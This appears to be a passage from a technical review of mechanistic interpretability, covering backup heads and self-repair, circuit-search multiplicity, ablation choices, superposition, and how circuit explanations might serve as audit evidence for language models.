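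| Heads working | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

If we start with both heads working and remove the first, the output falls by 1 in the AND and ADDER gates but doesn't change in the OR gate. If we start with neither working and restore the first, the output rises by 1 in the OR and ADDER gates but doesn't change in the AND gate. We therefore miss parts that have a substitute if we use only removal, and parts that are useful only together if we use only restoration.

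Most methods for finding circuits work by removing links, and they fail on OR gates in different ways. A search that tests one link at a time drops the first OR link it tests, because removing it doesn't change the output. The second link is then essential, so the search keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which link is kept. A search that estimates each link's importance from gradients leaves all the other links in place, so both OR links look useless. A search that learns which links to keep finds one of them, and its random starting values determine which.

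A circuit with only one link from each OR gate can still do the task alone. But it is incomplete, because the model can do the task without it by using the links that the search left out.

### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues therefore run two searches, both using a prompt and an altered version with a different answer. In the removal search, they replace signals in the original run with signals from the altered run. In the restoration search, they do the reverse. They label a link AND if it appears only in the removal search, OR if it appears only in the restoration search, and ADDER if it appears in both.

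They tried this on GPT-2 small with three existing search methods and three tasks, including the one about Mary and John. Cutting the two-way circuits out of the model did more damage than cutting out removal-only circuits of the same size. The difference was largest for the gradient method, as expected from the truth tables. The two kinds of circuit generally did the task about equally well when run alone.

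The two-way circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits per method with different random seeds and counted the links on which each pair differed. For 1,000-link circuits on the Mary and John task, searching both ways reduced the average difference by about 5 links for the gradient method, 22 for the one-at-a-time search and 90 for the learned selection. This fits the idea that removal searches pick among OR links arbitrarily. But the largest reduction may have another cause, because the two-way version of learned selection averages two separately trained results, which reduces random variation anyway. Comparing it with an average of two removal searches would have been fairer.

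On the Mary and John task, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates joined components with different functions. GPT-2 does seem to have backup components for this task, but ADDER gates, whose inputs add up, contributed the most to the output. The gate labels also depend on how many links each search is allowed to keep. If the restoration search keeps more than the removal search, some ADDER links end up labelled as OR. Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers equal, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee correct labels.

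### Backup heads

In the toy OR gate, both heads are always active, but a substitute could also stay inactive until another component fails. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found what looked like an example while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John then gives something to Mary.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. When the researchers disabled all three, Mary's lead over John in the model's scores fell by only 5%. Other heads had increased their contribution, and the researchers named the eight strongest "backup name movers".

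The name is a little misleading, because these heads were not all idle before the damage. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the last two copied the wrong name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that when the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of the eight as a group to Mary's lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the lead fell from 2.57 to 2.29.

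To check that this rise mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the eight backup heads at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. The backup heads' response therefore offsets part of the loss, but the model kept two thirds of its original lead without it.

Part of the rest comes from two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of whichever name the name movers promote. With the name movers gone, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

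Backup heads are hard to find in an undamaged model, where a completely idle backup looks the same as a useless component. Gong and colleagues measure how much damage removing each head does, before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by the increase. Their method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

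The evidence for such backups elsewhere is weaker. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The heads that the method picked were better replacements than random heads in all eight other models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

Even in GPT-2 small, the backup heads provide only part of a second route. In the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found, the backup heads take their input from the heads that steer attention away from "John", which also guide the name movers. If those shared heads failed, both the name movers and their backups would probably fail.

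### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had learned to cope with missing parts because its training used dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. Dropout may still strengthen the effect, since dropping whole heads during training made translation models less dependent on their most important head.

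McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage to one layer can spread to others.

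*The Hydra Effect* reports two ways a language model partly made up for a disabled attention layer. A later attention layer often contributed more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push down the score of the preferred word, also did so less when the word had less support. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost score.

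The second reason mattered more in deeper layers. When McGrath and colleagues disabled layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from feed-forward layers pushing the score down less. We therefore can't read the 70% as the share of the work that a second route takes over. It is also unclear whether the later attention layer replaces the missing information or only restores the score.

Single heads show the same pattern on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), removed heads of Pythia-1B one at a time and measured the effect over a million tokens of its training data. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, which is called self-repair, but removing them still caused a small, noticeable loss.

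Researchers don't yet know why a model would learn to compensate for missing layers, since nobody removes layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components, which would reward robustness. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) instead attributes the effect to hierarchical structure in the training data, which leads a model to spread its predictive power redundantly.

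### Takeover, release or rescaling?

A backup and a brake can look identical in an ablation experiment. Suppose component A contributes 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later component B responds when we remove A:

| Role of B | B with A present | B without A | Everything else | Score of intact model | Score without A | Score without A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
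| Brake | −3 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

In both cases, removing A lowers the score by only 1, because B's contribution rises by 3. Removing B as well lowers the score to 2 if B is a backup, since it was supplying the answer, but changes nothing further if B is a brake, since it had only stopped opposing the answer. In an OR gate where both parts are always active, B's output wouldn't change when A is removed.

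Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is usually the second case, in which removing a component exposes an opposing effect that was already there. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal of these core neurons gradually instead of deleting them, moving it from its normal value ($\lambda=1$) through neutral ($\lambda=0$) to the value it takes on the opposite statement ($\lambda=-1$).

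A component that switches on when the core fails should stay flat at first and then jump. Most of the components they tested followed a straight line instead:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the component's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to the core. If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and 1 when the core's signal is gone. Someone who compared only these two contributions would conclude that the component had switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it to make up for the lost signal, although its response rule had not changed.

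Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against it. This proportion isn't representative, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose output visibly promotes or suppresses words about truth. They also tested ten heads from the Mary and John circuit, and the seven that followed the line all worked against the name movers. Each point on a line is an average over many prompts, so the line could look smooth even if a component switched on abruptly at a different point for each prompt.

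A component that responds gradually can still take over and supply the answer. Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, and found that the backup heads contributed more each time and ended up strongly supporting the right name.

Normalisation can recover part of the score after a component is removed, even if no other component changes its output. Suppose the component contributes 2 out of a score of 6, and removing it makes the final vector 20% shorter. The last normalisation step scales the vector back up, which raises the remaining score from 4 to 5.

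This effect is real but doesn't explain most of the findings. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation fixed, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their increase. Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling, but their method replaces one normal value with another, so it may not shorten the vector much. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports switching off more and more of the heads that retrieve the answer in GPT-2 XL. The right answer kept its average lead even past the point where simple subtraction would have put it behind. Rescaling alone could hardly produce this result, because scaling a vector up can enlarge a lead but can't turn a deficit into one.

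In one of the senses set out earlier, a pathway is independent if removing another doesn't affect it. A backup that increases its contribution only when the main route fails can be sufficient, but it isn't independent in this sense. To measure how much of a prediction depends on routes that were already working, one could remove the main route and hold every later component at its original output, so that self-repair couldn't contribute to what remained.

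### Looking for a second set

The experiment by Yavuz on feed-forward neurons, described earlier, seems at first to offer strong evidence of spare routes. Overwriting 12 neurons often made a model prefer Simba to Scar, and two subsets with no neurons in common could sometimes each do this alone. How often varied between models, counting only the questions where overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer:

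| Model | Questions with two separate subsets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

As noted earlier, nearly additive effects could produce this pattern. The pattern is also evidence against the two sets of neurons being able to stand in for each other in producing "Scar". If they could, overwriting only one set should leave "Scar" in place, but overwriting either one was enough to lose it. For the original answer, the two sets therefore behave more like an AND gate than an OR gate. They are alternatives only as ways of pushing the model towards "Simba". Overwriting all 12 neurons both promoted the first-step answer and suppressed the final one, typically raising the score of the former by 4.1 and lowering that of the latter by 3.7.

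A more direct test is to remove a whole circuit and search for another. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this for sentences that call for either a person or an inanimate cause. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". In four models, including GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 3B, they found a circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

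They then removed that circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best circuit it found reproduced less than 0.05% of the difference in any of the models. Even when they removed only the 20 most important links, the best replacement reproduced between 2% and 6%. The damage was specific to those links, since removing any other set of 20 that they tried left at least 58% of the effect.

This is good evidence against a compact backup for the whole circuit. Punzo and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over a much larger set of links, or a backup that would show up only with other data or another search objective. A model can also fail after one set of links is removed even though a second sufficient set exists. In earlier work, researchers found two nearly separate sets of links in GPT-2 that could each complete the Mary and John sentences, but removing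 the first set still reduced the model to guessing.

The routes may also share an early bottleneck. One of the most important links in the animacy circuits runs from the input to the first feed-forward layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If a main route and its backup both needed that information, cutting this link would disable both. Backups like the ones in the Mary and John circuit replace a late step, so removing only the later links would be a better test for them.

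All of these experiments damage the model first. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) stresses that finding several interchangeable circuits in an undamaged model is a different result.

### The kind of ablation changes the verdict

A part can seem essential or not depending on what the experimenter replaces it with. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked a small model to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they probably carried no information about any particular capital. Setting them to zero removed a constant that the model relied on.

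For this reason, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, rather than with zeros. The average preserves the information that the head is passing on a name, but not which name. This is usually the better choice for studying alternative routes because it tests whether the missing information can still arrive another way.

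Ahmad and colleagues show how far zero can be from a neuron's neutral value. Suppose a neuron has a value of 12 on true statements and 10 on false ones. The neutral value is 11, so each kind of statement differs from it by 1. Zero differs from it by 11, in the same direction as false statements, so setting the neuron to zero sends "false" at 11 times the normal strength. On a false statement, this would strengthen the signal the experimenter meant to delete. Using the average over many statements comes closer to neutral, but it can still be wrong for a particular statement if the neuron's usual value there is different.

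Values from another input can hide a substitute because they can carry wrong information. Suppose two heads each add 2 to Mary's lead over John. If we remove the first head's output, the second keeps Mary ahead by 2. If we instead give the first head the output it would have when John is the right answer, it subtracts 2 and the lead disappears. The second head is an equally good substitute in both experiments, but only the first experiment shows this.

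Results for attention connections also depend on whether the experimenter cuts them before or after the softmax. The SSA experiments cut them before it, so some of the observed robustness may come from the remaining weights increasing automatically. Cutting the same connections after the softmax would show how much of the robustness comes from this increase.

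## Do different circuits for one behaviour mean different mechanisms?

Current tests suggest that different circuits for one behaviour usually don't mean different mechanisms. Two searches for the circuit behind one behaviour can return sets of links that hardly overlap, even though each set does the task. The model might have two separate routes to the answer, or it might have a single mechanism with many replaceable parts, and each search finds a different selection of them. The results so far fit a single mechanism better, although some of the most common tests would give the same result in either case.

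### How a search picks a circuit

A circuit search starts with prompts for one task and an altered version of each prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer. The search then selects which links between the model's components to keep. ACDC, a widely used method, works backwards from the output and tests one link at a time. It replaces the signal on that link with the signal from the altered prompt, and drops the link if the model's predictions stay close enough to the originals. Faster methods estimate every link's importance from gradients and keep the highest-ranked links. Researchers then run the model with only the chosen links intact to check that it still does the task.

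The circuit a search finds depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the model. As with the OR gates described earlier, the order of testing can determine which links are kept. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC went through the heads within each layer of GPT-2. On the Mary and John task, the resulting circuits had 353 links on average, but only 174 links appeared in all of them.

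The goal of the search also affects how different the circuits are, because a less demanding goal can be met in more ways. One measure of similarity is overlap, the number of links two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%.

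Some searches do give stable results. When Punzo and colleagues repeated their search for the circuits that distinguish people from inanimate causes, using different random seeds and example sentences, the circuits overlapped by 80–100%. But they ranked links by average importance, which tends to select the same links each time and could do so even if other links would have worked equally well.

A circuit search can also hide real differences in mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average each link's score over all the prompts and return one circuit. If a model handled half the prompts one way and half another way, the search would merge the two mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes finding a circuit for each prompt instead, then keeping the components that recur in a chosen share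 of those circuits.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every circuit, so they didn't have to choose a search method. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

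Each circuit could also be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only values above 1.5. Méloux and colleagues looked for interpretations that were consistent across a whole circuit and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

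They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried out the intermediate steps. To count as a match, the neurons had to respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one explanation when they started from circuits.

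These are counts of explanations, and there could be far fewer separate routes, because adding a harmless link to a working circuit creates another circuit to count, as with sets of attention connections. The number of explanations also fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four. A language model performs far more than four tasks, which may leave less room for spare circuits, but it is also much larger. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 working circuits.

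### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test whether circuits that look different also behave differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target word next.

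In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, with bands ranging from rarer to more common words. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In all but the smallest model, rarer words gave larger circuits. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (38.5% against 36.6% in the largest model). But repeated searches within one band also produced very different circuits, and only 21–27% of the links in the largest model appeared in all three runs.

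To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the links common to all five conditions and added links from the circuit for one word-frequency band. Links chosen for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the largest model, adding one band's links raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. This ratio was at least 81% in every model.

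The circuits still aren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92% of prompts with more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, the gap was reversed in four of the five models, while the links again helped across bands.

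High transfer can also come from links that support any prediction. In the earlier example about capitals, Yavuz set twelve neurons to zero. Doing the same on a new set of questions reduced the right answer's lead by 24%, almost as much as before, although the neurons seemed to carry no information about any particular capital. Similarly, many of the band-specific links in the copying study came from heads that attend mostly to the first token or spread their attention widely.

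### What the shared core shows

The strongest evidence for a common mechanism is a core of links that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In all the models above 70 million parameters, this core alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Links common to all five conditions came disproportionately from heads that attend to the previous token and, in most of the models, also from induction heads. The core therefore makes sense as a mechanism, because these two kinds of head are the two parts of the copying mechanism described earlier.

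But a link can belong to this core without being in every circuit. For example, if one step of a task can use any of links a, b and c, three searches might return a, one b and one c. The core then contains a and works perfectly, even though two of the five circuits lack it. The links common to all five circuits include none of the three, so they fail on their own. The largest model roughly fits this pattern, as the links common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. This suggests a shared mechanism in which some steps have substitutes.

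The researchers also copied the hidden state at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. Models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and copying within a band worked no better. But copying worked best late in the model, at layer 21 of 24 in the largest one. By then the hidden state probably already contains the answer, so copying it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

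To check whether these tests could have missed a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy a token from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not answering from the table, and removing feed-forward parts did the reverse. The models therefore used different mechanisms for the two rules.

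The tests detected this in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules, and links found for one rule did not help with the other.

This is a good check, but it leaves out the most important case for alternative routes, where two mechanisms give the same answer. The two rules gave different answers, so a circuit for one could not implement the other. Two routes to the same answer would each work on both rare and common words, so they would pass the transfer test just as a single mechanism does.

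### Keeping links or keeping whole components

Researchers can test a circuit by keeping only its chosen links, or by keeping every outgoing link of any component that has at least one chosen link. If a head has 100 outgoing links and the search chose three, the second, coarser test keeps all 100.

In the largest Pythia model, the links common to all five conditions (the core) had an accuracy of about 12% when tested link by link, but about 97% in the coarser test. Links outside the core accounted for this gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points.

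The coarser test is particularly unsuitable for studying alternative routes. It can restore a route that the search had cut, so that the route's effect is wrongly attributed to the circuit. It also can't distinguish between two circuits that use the same components but link them differently.

ACDC keeps or drops a link at all positions together, so testing by links can't show whether two bands use the same link at different positions. These circuits are therefore only indirect evidence about the attention connections that make up information pathways.

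### Do interchangeable circuits make the same mistakes?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings that other researchers had used or published, including the search method, the replacement for removed signals, the prompt wording and the measure of success. Miller and colleagues had already shown that such choices affect how well a circuit scores.

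Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%. More importantly, agreement between circuits on which examples they got right was barely higher than their accuracies would produce by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, contrary to the findings on copying.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
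|---|---|---|
| Main task | Copying a word | Mary and John |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and repeated searches | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuit accuracy | 88–96% on average above 70 million parameters | From 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Test of interchangeability | Similar accuracy in every condition | Success on the same examples |

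The circuits disagree partly because they differ in size. A third of Mahale's combinations produced a circuit with only 10 links, while more than a quarter produced one with 10,000. Even if a large circuit contained every link of a small one, their overlap would be 0.1%. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. Because these circuits don't work, their disagreement is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 has several mechanisms.

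Larger circuits worked well but still failed on different examples. To measure this, Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two circuits agree on whether an example is right or wrong, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples and kappa was 0.015, so chance alone would have given about 59.7%. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

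Two circuits can have a low kappa even if both are incomplete samples of the same mechanism. They may be missing different parts of it, and each may fail where its missing parts matter.

The copying circuits may also make different mistakes from one another. If two circuits are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share $p^2+(1-p)^2$ of examples, which is 79–92% at the average accuracies in the table. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured agreement of 78–93% and took it as a sign that the circuits were not systematically different, but unrelated errors would produce about the same agreement. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because circuits can have similar accuracy everywhere and still make different mistakes.

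### Circuits as audit evidence

Mahale's main concern is whether a company could use a circuit to explain its AI system to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. A circuit-based explanation would be poor evidence if a second competent analyst using the same software would have reported an incompatible one.

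To test this, Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of the combinations, described a large circuit in early layers. The next most common, given by 28.5%, described a small circuit in late layers.

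Requiring the same measure of success lowered the disagreement to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and ignoring size in the statement, lowered it to 27.1%. Random sets of links disagreed 38.2% of the time in that comparison, so the circuits contained some stable information about location.

Mahale proposes a rule for accepting such evidence. The company would list every setting a competent analyst could defend and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. A statement would be accepted only if a large enough share of the settings produced it. No type of statement reached 80%, the most lenient threshold in the study. The simplest explanation for an affected person had only two possible versions, and the more common one appeared in 73% of the combinations of settings.

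The rule is a useful check on whether analysts would agree, but they could all agree on something false if their methods shared a flaw. It also gives a circuit that does no better than guessing the same weight as one that is right 95% of the time. Counting only circuits that can do the task would fix the second problem. The numbers come from one small model and one task, and Mahale plans to repeat the test on Pythia-160M.

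*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking that findings hold across random seeds and reasonable changes in settings. If a mechanism has replaceable parts, a claim about particular links may fail this check while a claim about the shared core passes. A company that presented one circuit as the complete mechanism would overstate its evidence.

### Separate routes or samples of one mechanism?

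Suppose a task has two steps, and we find two different circuits for it. The circuits could be separate routes, one using links a and b and the other using c and d. They could also share the first step, with both using link s, followed by b in one circuit and d in the other. Or many links could each add a little to the right answer, so that any large enough group of them can perform the task.

| Test | Separate routes | Shared step, replaceable second step | Many small contributions |
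|---|---|---|---|
| Run one circuit alone | Works | Works | Works |
| Remove that circuit from the model | Still works | Fails | Depends on how much is left |
| Join the early links of one circuit to the late links of the other | Fails | Works | Works if the total is large enough |
| Remove links one at a time | No effect until both routes break | Sudden failure when s goes | Steady decline in the score |

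Most studies test circuits by running them alone, which can't distinguish the three cases. Removing a whole circuit is more informative, and the results count against separate routes. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a copying circuit, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. They replaced the removed signals with those from prompts without the repeated words. These prompts suggest no particular wrong answer, so misleading information is unlikely to explain the failure. If the model had a second complete route outside the circuit, it should usually have kept working, unless the removal disrupted that route too.

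GPT-2 also seems to rely on a shared core for the Mary and John task. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches that penalised overlap, and only 11 links appeared in every circuit. Three of these links, on their own, gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, the search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

It did find good circuits without the three links when the sentences were split by name order, but the split makes the task easier. If every sentence has the form "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a ball to", the answer is always the first name, and a circuit can succeed by copying whatever name is in that position. These circuits therefore don't show that the three links are replaceable in the full task.

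Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically for many different circuits. If two sets of links make nearly the same total contribution to the output, and the right answer has a large enough lead, both sets will give that answer. Their theorem assumes that two such sets exist, which they argue is likely because a model has so many possible sets of links. The argument supports the idea of many small contributions at least as well as the idea of separate routes, since different selections from one large sum can have the same total.

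*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test for substitutes that a circuit has left out. Researchers remove the same part from the isolated circuit and the full model. If the removal damages the circuit much more, something outside the circuit may be compensating in the full model. In the paper's two examples on computer code, one circuit seemed complete, while the other may have missed some redundant parts. Self-repair could produce the same result, so researchers would still need to find the substitute and remove it too.

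The two nearly separate GPT-2 circuits described earlier share 96 links. A simple next step would be to remove the first circuit but keep those links. If the model then worked, losing them would explain why it failed before. Joining the early links of one circuit to the late links of the other would then show whether their later steps are interchangeable.

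## Do overlapping sub-networks do the same job or different jobs?

Most of the evidence suggests that overlapping sub-networks do different jobs, though some parts of a model do have partial substitutes. Two sub-networks can overlap because they are versions of the same computation, as the pathways hypothesis proposes. They can also overlap because a model has more computations to learn than it has heads and neurons, so each head and neuron has to serve several. In the second case, cutting one sub-network removes an ability that the others lack.

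### Packing more features than dimensions

The second explanation relies on superposition, which means representing more features than a vector has dimensions. Suppose a model has only two numbers to record whether a text mentions a chicken, a fox or a goose. It can give each animal a direction 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for the chicken, (−0.5, 0.87) for the fox and (−0.5, −0.87) for the goose.

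To check for an animal, the next layer takes the dot product of the stored vector and that animal's direction, and sets negative results to zero. If the text mentions only the fox, the check gives 1 for the fox and 0 for the other two. If it mentions the fox and the chicken, the model stores the sum of their vectors, and the checks for those two animals each give only 0.5. If it mentions all three, the vectors cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once.

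Suppose we set the second number to zero. The chicken is unaffected, but the fox and the goose become indistinguishable. Their representations use both numbers, but neither number duplicates the other.

### Many small networks in one large one

This example stores features but doesn't compute with them. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) argues that whole small networks can share a larger one in a similar way, as long as each input needs only a few of the small networks. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version of the idea to store many models in a single set of weights and retrieve them individually.

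Some of the 2024 error calculations were wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects them. The corrected version packs $T$ small circuits, each with $d$ neurons per layer, into a network with $D$ neurons per layer. No more than $z$ of the circuits are active on any input. The construction has three steps:

1. Assign each circuit neuron to $S$ neurons of the large network, so that neurons from two different circuits never have more than one of these in common.
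2. Write the circuit neuron's value to all $S$ of them, and read it back as their average.
3. Shuffle the assignments at every layer, so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

With $S=5$, a neuron from another active circuit can shift a reading by at most a fifth of its own value. Most of the remaining noise comes from active circuits leaking into idle ones, which then pass the leakage back in the next layer. Idle circuits therefore have to ignore small inputs. For the errors to stay small in every circuit and on every input, the number of circuits can't exceed roughly

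$$T_{\max}\approx\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Each layer of the large network has $D^2$ weights and the circuits need $Td^2$, so the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network that holds them. Storage alone is much cheaper, since the number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

In practice, the limit seems to be far lower. A network with $D=1{,}000$ and $d=4$ has room for 250 circuits if each has its own neurons, while the formula gives 62,500 if one circuit is active at a time. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a hand-built network of this size, in which each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector when switched on. Fitting in even about 500 circuits was hard, because noise began to ruin the computation within a few layers. This doesn't contradict the formula, which applies to extremely wide networks and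 ignores constants. But Bushnaq doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit. In early attempts to take apart models like GPT-2 small, he rarely found more separate pieces of circuits than a layer has neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network of width $d$ can emulate a sparse logic circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, again ignoring logarithms. These results show what networks could do, but real transformers may work differently. The corrected construction has no attention or residual stream, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights, which ordinary transformers don't have.

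The capacity formula also suggests a reason not to expect many spare copies. If every circuit had a duplicate that ran alongside it, $z$ would double and the limit on $T$ would fall to a quarter of its value. Half of those circuits would be duplicates, so the limit on different circuits would fall to an eighth.

The construction has a limited kind of redundancy because it keeps five copies of each circuit neuron. If a neuron's value is 1 and one copy drops to 0, the average falls to 0.8, and the circuit may still work. But all five copies hold the result of the same computation, so a network can tolerate random damage without having a second route.

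### Two routes to one sum

Parallel routes can also each supply a different part of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised addition table for single digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

Neither route is enough alone, because the first can't distinguish 95 from 94 and the second can't distinguish 95 from 85. Together they give the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. In the terms used earlier, the routes form an AND gate and are not alternatives.

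Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit route on a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year. The model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and predicted 1995. When they replaced the features for "6 + 9" with those for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected if this route handles only that digit. But their method doesn't explain how attention patterns form, so it can't show whether the two routes use separate attention connections.

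Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts Claude's mixture of methods with the clean digit-by-digit algorithms of small models trained only on arithmetic.

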